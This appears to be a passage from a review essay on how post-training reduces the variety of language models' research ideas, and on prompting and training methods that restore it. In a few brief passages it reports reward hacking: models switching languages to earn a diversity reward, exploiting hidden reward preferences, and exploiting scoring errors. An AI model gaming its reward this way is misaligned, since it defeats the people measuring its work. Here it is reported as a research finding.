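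The version of the work that *Nature* published in May 2026 adds a less obvious proposal. Robin suggested improving the same waste clearance by changing the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug never given to people. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. This is a promising sign that a post-trained model can suggest something unusual, although literature checks often miss earlier work.

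### The proofs of autumn 2026

The results hardest to reconcile with the worry about post-training come from mathematics and computer science. Maier (2026) explains one in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. In October an OpenAI model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

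An internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions on which computer scientists had based many other results. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that the lowest possible exponents in the running times were 2 and 3, respectively. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard it is to satisfy a long list of simple logical conditions.

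These models had almost certainly gone through heavy post-training, though the companies don't appear to have described it. They also don't appear to have published how many attempts the models made, how many approaches they abandoned or how many other problems they failed to solve. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether the winning idea appeared in a typical attempt or only once in many thousands.

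The origin of the 3SUM proof is better known. One of the two researchers who wrote it up had suspected since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had suggested a way to refute them. A doctoral student tried it on several of the algebraic objects behind fast matrix multiplication, but none of them worked. Nobody had touched the student's notes since March 2023. The model used the same approach with an object from a 1982 paper by Don Coppersmith. The researcher later found that publicly available Claude models needed only two simple prompts to reach the same result, given the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that had posed the conjectures. Someone who already knew the answer had chosen those three documents, so the prompts contained much of the idea.

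The experts in this case had already thought of the approach but lacked the right object to try it on. A model that reliably proposes the standard approaches and tries them on one object after another could find such a proof even if its ideas were not very varied. The discovery therefore counts against the assumption that major advances need an idea few people would propose.

The matrix result may be different, since it contradicted what many experts believed. But a surprising conclusion can come from familiar methods, and experts are still working through the proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already explained the faster method to other researchers before the end of October. According to the website that hosts Anthropic's paper, people understand "some parts" of it. Specialists can't say how unusual its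 ideas are until they understand the rest.

OpenAI's November paper also contained a major new result that nobody had asked for. On the way to its main proof, the post-trained model showed that a certain type of circuit for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians noticed it after publication, while OpenAI had not.

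### How fast tests make up for narrow output

These proofs show that models can still make important discoveries after post-training, which refutes the strongest version of the worry. They also show that repeatedly proposing and testing ideas can make up for a good deal of lost diversity when the tests are as fast and reliable as a proof checker.

Suppose a model finds the right approach to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding it at least once. If post-training makes the approach ten times rarer, the chance falls to 39%, but 50,000 attempts bring it back to 99%. The narrower model can still make the discovery, but it needs ten times as many attempts. A company that can afford the extra computing may accept this in return for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

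In a laboratory that can run only ten experiments, the same model has a 1% chance of success before its output narrows and 0.1% afterwards. More computing can't make up the difference unless something can pick out the promising ideas before testing, and models are still poor at that when they have no results to learn from. A failed proof attempt can also show the model which step to fix, whereas a failed experiment often has several possible explanations.

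As in *TasteVal*, people had already decided the problems were worth solving. No experiment has compared the discoveries with those of a model with more varied output, given the same amount of computing, so the proofs don't show whether reduced diversity has prevented other discoveries.

Co-Scientist and Robin are the closest evidence for fields where tests are slow, and they show that post-trained models can propose hypotheses worth testing. To find out whether more variety would help, a laboratory could run Robin's loop with two versions of one model, one trained to give more varied answers, and count the useful results each version produces from the same number of experiments. Bacterial experiments that take days would be a practical start, since a laboratory could fit dozens of rounds into a year.

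## Getting more varied ideas without retraining the model

The biologist can't retrain the model she uses, but she can change her prompt, and software can change how several copies of a model work together. These changes often take few resources and can make answers clearly more varied. But researchers have mostly tried them on stories, slogans and product ideas, and nobody seems to have tested whether the extra variety leads to more successful experiments.

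### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside their account of typicality bias, changes only the prompt. The user asks the model to write five possible responses, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. The user repeats the prompt to get more responses, so thirty take six calls. Asking for too many in one call lowers their quality.

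Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because different prompts have different most likely responses. A model that always gave its single most likely response would propose the second repair system every time the biologist asked for one explanation. If she asked for five, it would list different explanations, because a list that repeats one explanation five times is very unlikely text. If she also asked for probabilities, the most likely response would be a list that reflects how common each explanation was in the training data. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet assigned US states probabilities close to their frequencies in a large collection of web text.

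Zhang and colleagues expect a prompt for a plain list to spread answers evenly, and a prompt that also asks for probabilities to restore the base model's uneven spread. For the four families of explanation discussed earlier, the effective number of families is 4 with an even spread and 3.1 with the base model's spread. If they are right, a researcher who only wants variety should prefer the plain list.

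In their experiments, however, the probabilities added variety. People compared pairs of outputs and rated them from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per prompt | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The raters judged features such as plot and the setup of a joke, so the gain in variety wasn't only in wording. For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking the model for a list.

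*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of that gap came from putting the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, since a plain list requested there covered 76%. The biologist might therefore get most of the benefit by asking for a plain list in her own message.

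Verbalized Sampling somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, as rated by an AI judge, but less for larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Variants that had the model think first, or asked for more batches in the same conversation, avoided this loss of quality.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. They had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompt, then fine-tuned small models on the problems and on solutions from another model. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with problems written one per prompt, but rose to 34.3% when the prompt asked for a plain list and to 36.1% when it also asked for probabilities. More varied problems made better training data, but a hypothesis also has to be true to be useful.

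### Repetition between conversations and within them

A model's ideas can lack variety because it starts every conversation with similar ideas or because it gets stuck on its first idea within a conversation. Verbalized Sampling doesn't distinguish between these problems, but Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) measured them separately in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view.

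People know different things, so they start from different places. Deng and colleagues call this knowledge partitioning, and a model lacks it because it learns from everyone's text at once. Within a session, both people and models tend to stay close to their early ideas, which psychologists call fixation.

To measure variety in ideas rather than wording, the researchers had a model sort each product by health goal, psychological need and physical form, which gives 810 possible combinations. They avoided relying on embeddings because an embedding model had scored a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope as much more similar (0.71) than two differently worded suggestions to eat more fruit (0.37).

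In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o's. After that, people and GPT-4o sessions both added about 1.02 new categories per idea. GPT-4o's disadvantage therefore came from its sessions starting with more similar ideas, and those sessions showed no more fixation on earlier ideas than people did.

Deng and colleagues used a different prompt for each problem. To vary the starting points, they gave each session a persona, such as a veterinary technician or a museum curator, drawn at random from a public collection. To reduce fixation, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then expand them. They call this chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows how many combinations 99 sessions covered. For comparison, the 99 people covered 208.

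| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Titles first, then revision | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Random personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Both | 264 | 274 | 263 |

With both prompts, all three models covered more combinations than people did. Personas alone made GPT-4o's fixation worse, lowering its rate of new categories to 0.88 per idea. Adding the revision step raised that rate to 1.07, but the step didn't help people. Random personas worked better for GPT-4o than personas based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs, which covered 164 combinations.

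Part of the gain may come from the model producing all ten ideas at once in the sessions where it revised its titles, rather than one by one as in the other sessions. When Deng and colleagues had the model revise but still present its ideas one by one, the two prompts together still gave the most varied ideas, but with a smaller lead over personas alone.

The study leaves open how variety relates to feasibility and usefulness. A persona can add variety by producing irrelevant ideas, and the biologist may get little from a museum curator's view of DNA repair. She could instead use the personas of an evolutionary biologist, a radiation chemist and a technician who suspects the equipment. Deng and colleagues suggest judging a set of personas by how varied its first ideas are, which she could check in a few minutes.

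Newer models may produce even less varied ideas. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's. Deng and colleagues suspect that newer post-training is the cause, but they had no base model for comparison, and they ran GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort.

### Putting randomness into the prompt

A persona changes what the model thinks about, so it can also pull ideas off topic. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instead adds randomness that has no subject matter. Its prompt tells the model to write a random string of characters and use it to choose an answer. For example, the model might list five explanations numbered 0 to 4, add up the characters' numerical codes and divide by five. If the total is 1,234, the remainder is 4, so the model gives explanation 4.

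The choice can be nearly even although models are bad at producing random text. Let $d$ measure how far the remainder from a single character is from an even spread over $M$ options, where 0 means perfectly even. If the characters are independent and $M$ is prime, the unevenness of the final choice after $n$ characters is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\,(2d)^n.$$

With five options and $d = 0.25$, ten characters bring this below 0.001. Misaki and Akiba also prove a similar result for characters that depend on each other, using a more complicated calculation than a sum.

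On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 4.70 distinct answers in eight attempts with an ordinary request for diversity and 6.19 with the random string. The benchmark's utility score also rose, from 5.17 to 5.92. But the ordinary prompt used a temperature of 0.6. Raising it to 1.0, without the string, produced more than half of the gain in variety (5.57 distinct answers) and a higher utility score than the string did (6.03).

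For most requests in this test, DeepSeek-R1 listed candidates and used the string to pick one. This stops a model from always giving its most likely answer, but if the biologist's model lists the same five explanations every time, a hundred conversations will still give her only five. For creative requests, DeepSeek-R1 more often used the string to choose several parts of an answer separately, which allows many more combinations. The biologist could ask for this directly. For example, she could have the model choose a protein, a type of damage and a stage of growth at random and then look for a mechanism that connects them, though many combinations would make no biological sense.

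The method needs a model that can do the arithmetic, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail. Misaki and Akiba don't recommend it for questions with a single correct answer.

### Planning the directions first

Some methods show a model earlier answers and ask for something different, which requires generating one set of answers before the set the user will see. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested whether a model could avoid its usual answers without seeing them. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects.

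The simplest change was to ask the model for a response that would stand out from others it might give to the same task. This raised the average distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the model, and used about 10% more tokens. Automatic quality scores rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. The comparison prompt already included a request for a novel response, so the gain came from mentioning the other possible responses.

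In a stronger method, the model first proposed five broad directions in one call. Software then requested thirty answers in each direction, all in parallel. Combined with the instruction to stand out, this gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost. Having the model rewrite answers after seeing earlier ones could also produce very varied sets, but it cost much more once the researchers included the cost of generating the first set.

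These gains are less certain than those of Deng and colleagues to reflect more varied ideas, because the main measure here was distance between embeddings. The quality scores have limits too. The slogan score measured how rarely phrases were repeated, which is partly a measure of variety, and the story score measured creativity, which doesn't indicate whether a hypothesis is plausible.

Planning could suit the biologist's problem well. One call to the model might divide the possible causes into other repair systems, protection from damage, slower growth, contamination and errors in the radiation dose. Asking for four hypotheses in each group would then give her twenty. However, the plan comes from the same model, so any kind of cause it overlooks will be missing from all twenty.

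### Spreading ideas across a research community

If many scientists ask the same model what to work on, each may get a sensible suggestion that others have also received. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a system called DivAlign. They tested it on 95 AI researchers, using public records of their work.

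DivAlign first builds a profile of each researcher from their biography and up to fifteen papers. It then proposes five directions for each person and has a model score how well each direction fits. The score $A$ averages whether the researcher could do the work, could judge the relevant literature and would learn something new. Finally, the system repeatedly picks the researcher and direction with the highest value of

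$$A - 0.2\,\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the direction's similarity to the closest one it has already assigned. A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 gets 0.66. One with a slightly worse fit of 0.77 but a similarity of only 0.40 gets 0.69, so the system prefers it.

| | Similarity to closest other idea | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One idea from a brief profile | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| One idea from a detailed profile | 0.706 | 0.772 |
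| Best of five ideas from a detailed profile | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| DivAlign | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Detailed profiles made the ideas fit each researcher better but did not make them more varied. Variety increased when the system could choose from several ideas per researcher, and increased further when it took other researchers' ideas into account. The process took 285 model calls, three per researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, proposed ideas that fit better but were more similar to each other, and the selection step removed most of the difference in similarity between the two models.

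Sixteen AI researchers compared sets of five ideas without knowing which method had produced them. On breadth, distinctness and quality, they preferred DivAlign's sets to those from brief profiles more often than the reverse. The task was real research planning, and the researchers' judgements support the embedding scores. But nobody carried out the ideas, and a language model assigned the fit scores.

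DivAlign helps a field more than an individual because it gives each person one direction. A biologist who needs twenty explanations for one result would have to adapt it. She could skip the profiles and use the same formula to choose from a long list of explanations, scoring each for plausibility instead of fit.

### Why more agents can mean fewer ideas

Letting several agents discuss a problem can reduce the variety of their ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, most of them from groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each group discussed a topic and then wrote one proposal.

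Chen and colleagues blame what they call structural coupling. Agents that work separately see only the topic, while agents in a discussion also read each other's messages, so an early suggestion influences every later message. The group also has to settle on one proposal at the end.

A simple vote shows how this can narrow the results. Suppose an agent working alone proposes a familiar approach 60% of the time and a less familiar one 40%. If three agents adopt whichever approach most of them prefer, they choose the familiar one 65% of the time. Seven agents choose it 71% of the time. Pressure to agree can have the same effect in a real discussion, even without a vote.

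The form of the discussion strongly affected how varied the proposals were. Groups of early-career personas without a leader produced proposals with a Vendi score of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of expert personas from different fields. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 against 7.88 out of 10. When all the agents spoke as equals, senior personas gave more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone didn't cause the experts' lower variety. The proposals probably differed in ideas as well as wording, because five doctoral students who compared sets of them agreed with the Vendi score 87% of the time.

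Increasing the group from three agents to seven reduced the Vendi score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so more than doubling the number of agents added only about 6% more variety. The drop per agent looks worse than it is because each group writes one proposal, whatever its size.

Two changes to the agents' discussion helped keep ideas varied. In one, borrowed from human meetings, every agent wrote down its ideas before reading anyone else's, which gave the most variety at the start. In the other, software split the agents into small random groups each round, which kept disagreement going for longer. Neither change always helps, and small groups seemed to reduce variety with the reasoning model o1-mini, although that comparison also changed the personas.

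Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of interaction matters more than the model. Their results support this for DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-5.1's proposals stayed in a narrow range under every arrangement they tried, which suggests that the model itself is a limit. Their main comparisons are also between different kinds of discussion, while a laboratory deciding whether to use agents at all would need to compare discussion with the same number of calls made by agents working alone. A single model with varied prompts may well do better than agents in discussion.

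### Pairing a base model with a post-trained one

Where a base model is available, software can use its varied outputs directly. The best evidence is still from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which tested a hybrid of a base model and a trained model. The hybrid used the trained model's choice only where the two disagreed, and over many attempts it solved more competition problems than either model alone.

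The same rule could fail for hypotheses. If the two models disagree on the word that names the mechanism, the hybrid uses the post-trained model's most likely word and loses the variety it was meant to keep. It might be safer for the base model to propose mechanisms and the post-trained model to remove nonsense and rewrite the rest clearly. Removing nonsense is much easier than choosing the best idea, which models do poorly. No study seems to have tried this on research questions, and the companies behind the strongest models generally don't offer their base versions.

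### Suppressed or erased

If a new prompt restores variety, post-training had suppressed that variety but not erased it. Personas are weaker evidence of this than Verbalized Sampling, because the new ideas may come from information the persona adds.

Zhang and colleagues' test on the Tulu 3 models suggests that some stages of training reduce variety in a way that prompting can reverse, while others cause more lasting losses. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout. The prompt therefore made up for the further loss from DPO, but not for all of the loss from fine-tuning. Some of the remaining one-third loss may reflect fewer bad poems, which would not be a drawback.

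Researchers could test whether prompts recover good ideas that post-training made rare. They would first collect hypotheses from a base model, have specialists select the plausible ones, and identify those that the post-trained version almost never gives when asked directly. They could then try each prompting method and count how many of these rare hypotheses it produces. Any that still don't appear after thousands of attempts are effectively lost, and recovering them would require changing the training.

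## Training methods that keep a model exploring

Developers can also try to change the training to prevent the loss of variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every answer separately, so a model earns the most reward by repeating whatever works best. Newer methods score a group of attempts by its best answer, add a bonus for unusual answers, or bring back good answers that the model has stopped giving.

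### Rewarding one success in several attempts

Ordinary RLVR raises $p$, the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Pass@k training raises $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The derivative shows how much a small rise in $p$ is worth under this objective:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

Under the ordinary objective this weight is always 1. With $k=8$, it is about 5.6 for a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%. It drops below 1 at a success rate of about 26%, so training shifts effort from problems the model often solves to problems it rarely solves. This should reduce the interference that *POPE* (2026) describes, where improving on problems the model can already solve hinders learning to solve new ones.

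A larger weight can't help when every rollout in a group fails, since the model then learns nothing from the group under either objective.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, built this objective into a variant of GRPO. The model writes 32 rollouts per problem. A formula then scores each rollout as if the algorithm had formed every possible group of $k$ rollouts, rewarded each group that contained a correct answer, and shared the result among the group's members. With $k=8$, a correct rollout scores 0.65 if four of the 32 are correct, but 0.035 if sixteen are. Ordinary GRPO would give it 2.6 and 1 in the same two cases.

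Chen and colleagues report that, for $k=8$, updates are strongest when a quarter of the rollouts are correct, compared with half in ordinary training. But their formula gives an eighth for $k=8$ and a quarter for $k=4$. Either way, training concentrates on harder problems.

The table shows the percentage of Enigmata logic puzzles that two Qwen2.5 models solved.

| | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
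|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary training | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k training | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary training | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The smaller model gained a lot, even at pass@1, while the larger one gained little. Perhaps the larger model already solved enough puzzles for ordinary training to work well. Some of the smaller model's final improvement came from one type of puzzle, code-breaking, where its pass@1 rose from 14% to 97% in the last stage.

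### Entropy bonuses

An older remedy adds the Shannon entropy of the model's answers, $H(\pi)$, to the objective with a weight $\lambda$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) + \lambda H(\pi).$$

The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{R(y)/\lambda}$, by the same algebra as for RLHF. So two correct answers become equally likely, even if one was much rarer before training.

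The bonus also spreads probability over nonsense. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.005, then at the optimum each correct answer is about $10^{87}$ times as likely as any particular wrong one. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless, so together they would take almost all the probability. Real training stops long before this point and usually measures entropy token by token, so the calculation shows only the direction of the bonus's effect.

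Chen and colleagues added an entropy bonus to ordinary training and found that a weight of 0.005 could make the model collapse. Weights of 0.001 and 0.003 avoided collapse but did worse than pass@k training, and performance could fall as training continued.

The bonus can reduce accuracy even when only correct answers receive it. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tested such a method on two small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on pass@1 than it did with GRPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 fell from 20.9% before training to 5.3% afterward, while 99% of the equations in its answers were different from each other.

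Entropy seems more useful as a measure of exploration. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ranked problems by the entropy of the model's answers. They used ordinary training on the half with higher entropy, where the model was already exploring, and pass@k training on the other half. This worked better than using either method on all the problems.

### Rewards for differing from other answers

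A developer can also reward differences between answers directly. DivPO does this by changing how training pairs for DPO are chosen. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer in the pair is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones.

DARLING puts the same idea into reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing and used it to sort each group of $G$ rollouts into clusters. If rollout $i$ has quality $r_i$ and belongs to a cluster of size $c_i$, its reward is

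$$r_i \times \frac{G-c_i}{G-1}.$$

Suppose a model gives eight explanations of the radiation result, all with a quality of 0.8. Five propose a second repair system, two propose a mix-up of strains and one proposes slower growth. Each repair explanation earns a reward of 0.34, each mix-up explanation earns 0.69 and the slower-growth explanation earns 0.80. The average across all eight is 0.49, so training makes the repair explanation less likely and the other two more likely, although all three are equally good. A weakness is that a unique explanation with a quality of only 0.35 would earn slightly more than a repair explanation.

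The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat requests. The table shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench and the win rate on creative writing prompts, as judged by GPT-4o.

| | Distinct answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 7.1% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 61.1% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 54.4% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 68.8% |

DARLING avoided the loss of variety that GRPO caused, but barely increased variety beyond the starting model's level. Its lead in quality may come from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since GRPO without that step won 68.1% of the time. That version of GRPO still produced only 2.28 distinct answers, so the diversity reward explains the difference in variety.

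DARLING also helped in mathematics. On four competitions, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING had an average pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% with GRPO, and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. When Li and colleagues rewarded distinct word sequences instead of distinct meanings, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Other methods differ in how they measure variety. DGRPO, which *Creative Priming* (2026) compares with DARLING, uses the average distance between embeddings. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) points out that a model can raise this average by producing a few widely separated clusters of answers. Its method, DQO, instead uses the determinant of the table of similarities between answers. For two answers with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$. For a group of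 any size, it is zero if any two answers are identical.

### Replaying answers that training suppresses

None of these rewards can help an approach that is missing from the rollouts. Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated how often that happens, using two approaches that always earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one approach became so rare that a group of rollouts contained less than one example of it on average. That approach recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

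Their remedy, Targeted Adaptive Replay, saves varied answers before training starts. The model answers each problem 128 times, and the software keeps up to three correct answers whose embeddings are far apart. During training, it checks whether a saved answer has become less likely. If $b$ is the average fall in the log-probability of its tokens, the strength of the correction is

$$g = \max(1-e^{-b},\,0).$$

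If every token has half its original probability, $g$ is 0.5. If the answer has become more likely, $g$ is zero and training on that answer stops. A similar formula focuses the correction on the tokens that have lost the most probability. Zhou's anchoring keeps a model near its starting point on whole problems, whereas replay protects particular answers.

The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems. "Equations" is the percentage of equations in eight answers that were distinct.

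| | 0.5B: pass@1 | pass@8 | Equations | 1.5B: pass@1 | pass@8 | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9 | 44.2 | 51 | 36.7 | 59.9 | 48 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 44 | 37.9 | 60.2 | 40 |
| Entropy bonus for correct answers | 5.3 | 18.9 | 99 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 49 |
| DQO | 14.7 | 29.8 | 72 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 54 |
| Constant replay | 21.7 | 45.3 | 46 | 37.6 | 59.3 | 44 |
| Adaptive replay | 24.9 | 46.9 | 48 | 41.2 | 61.1 | 43 |

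Adaptive replay had the best accuracy and restored roughly half of the equation variety that GRPO had removed. DQO produced much more variety but solved fewer problems than the untrained models, so many of its extra approaches were probably wrong.

The accuracy gains are somewhat uncertain because one of the six sets, AMC23, has only 40 problems but counts as much as the others. Four extra problems solved there account for half of the larger model's lead over GRPO at pass@1, and two account for most of its lead at pass@8.

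There is better evidence that adaptive replay preserves the starting model's correct answers. After training with it, at most 4% of those answers, including answers to problems outside the training set, had become at least ten times less likely.

Both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so replay protected only the variety that remained after that tuning. A developer could instead replay answers saved from the original base model. For hypotheses, a person would also have to choose which answers to save, because no program can check them.

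### Aiming for the single best result

Many research results get a score, such as a program's speed, rather than a simple right or wrong. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the pass@k objective to scores, so that training raises the expected best score among $k$ attempts.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) pursued a related aim with TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model on the single problem it is trying to solve. A chatbot developer wants good answers on average because people will use the model many times, but a researcher who wants a faster program needs only one that beats the best known, and can throw away the failures and the trained model.

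TTT-Discover maximises

$$J_\beta = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the score of an attempt. When $\beta$ is small, this ranks strategies much as the average does. As $\beta$ grows, the best results dominate. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The second has an average of only 0.27, but in twenty attempts it has an 88% chance of reaching 0.9. With $\beta=2$ the objective favours the safe strategy, and with $\beta=10$ it favours the risky one. The software adjusts $\beta$ during training, since too high a value makes early training unstable.

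New attempts usually start from earlier solutions. The software favours those that have led to high scores but also gives neglected ones a turn. On a task that involved speeding up a program for AI chips, the best running times in microseconds were:

| Objective | Building on earlier solutions | Starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

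The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. The training objective made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. When the model could build on earlier solutions, training for the average result saved 75 microseconds and training for the best result saved 858. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

A run cost about $500 and made 25,600 attempts with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The method also improved the best known bounds on two mathematical problems, including one that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. At removing noise from measurements of gene activity, it scored 0.71 on one dataset, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method. An evolutionary search without training reached 0.70, so training added little there.

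Rewarding a model only for new records can make successes too rare for it to learn from. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) compared rewards on three tasks, scored so that 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result. Rewarding attempts that beat the record gave an average of 0.29, while a version with a threshold based on the search's own scores reached 1.03.

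An objective that rewards the best result can still narrow the search. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B on four mathematical problems and sorted the solutions into families of algorithms. By the end, one family made up 82% to 93% of the working solutions. They used groups of eight rollouts, compared with 64 in the original experiments, which probably made rare families easier to lose.

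One method adds a bonus for attempts on which five slightly different versions of the model disagree. If every version gives each of two possible next tokens 50%, entropy is high but the versions agree, since either token may be fine. If some versions are certain of one token and the rest are certain of the other, the average prediction may still be 50% each, but the model has something to learn. An entropy bonus can't distinguish between these cases.

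The bonus raised the effective number of families from about 1.6 to 2.7 on average. The best score improved on three of the four problems, by 0.2% to 0.4%, and fell very slightly on the fourth. These differences are small and come from one run per problem. *CURIO* (2026) also found more varied code after adding a reward for curiosity, but cautions that different code doesn't necessarily contain different ideas.

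A search may not need to change the model's weights. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the training in TTT-Discover with notes that the system updates as it learns from its attempts. On the problems they tested, they found the notes effective and cheaper than training.

Training for average reward contributed to the narrowing that Si and colleagues saw when they trained a model on experimental results, so training for the best result might have suited that task better. But training for the best result makes scoring errors more dangerous, because a single attempt can get the top score by exploiting one. The biologist also lacks the thousands of attempts and the gradually rising score that TTT-Discover needs.

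### Stories that still follow one pattern

Most of these methods look successful when researchers compare words or embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, argues that such measures are too superficial to reveal the similar openings and emotional arcs it found in stories. Its preliminary analysis traced the similarity to hidden preferences in the reward, which the model increasingly exploited during training.

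For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to stories that open with the weather and have a hopeful ending. A language model could score well on both that reward and a diversity bonus by changing the characters and setting while keeping the same structure. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes the related criticism that word counts and embedding distances don't identify which features of a story are worth preserving, and it measures themes, emotions and style separately.

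Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained Olmo 3 models still wrote logically distinct stories, though the stories had become closer in meaning. This is consistent with the workshop paper, because two stories can describe incompatible events and still have the same emotional arc.

The same problem could affect hypotheses. After training with a diversity reward, a model might give the biologist twenty explanations in which a protein takes over the repair, with a different protein named in each. A classifier could count these as twenty ideas, although none of them involves slower growth or a mix-up of strains. Developers could guard against this by having biologists sort hypotheses by type of mechanism and then rewarding variety across those types.

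### What researchers have tried on research ideas

The evidence for pass@k training, adaptive replay and entropy bonuses comes from mathematics and puzzles, and nobody seems to have tested any of them on open-ended research ideas. Best-result methods have worked on real research problems, but only where a program could score the solutions.

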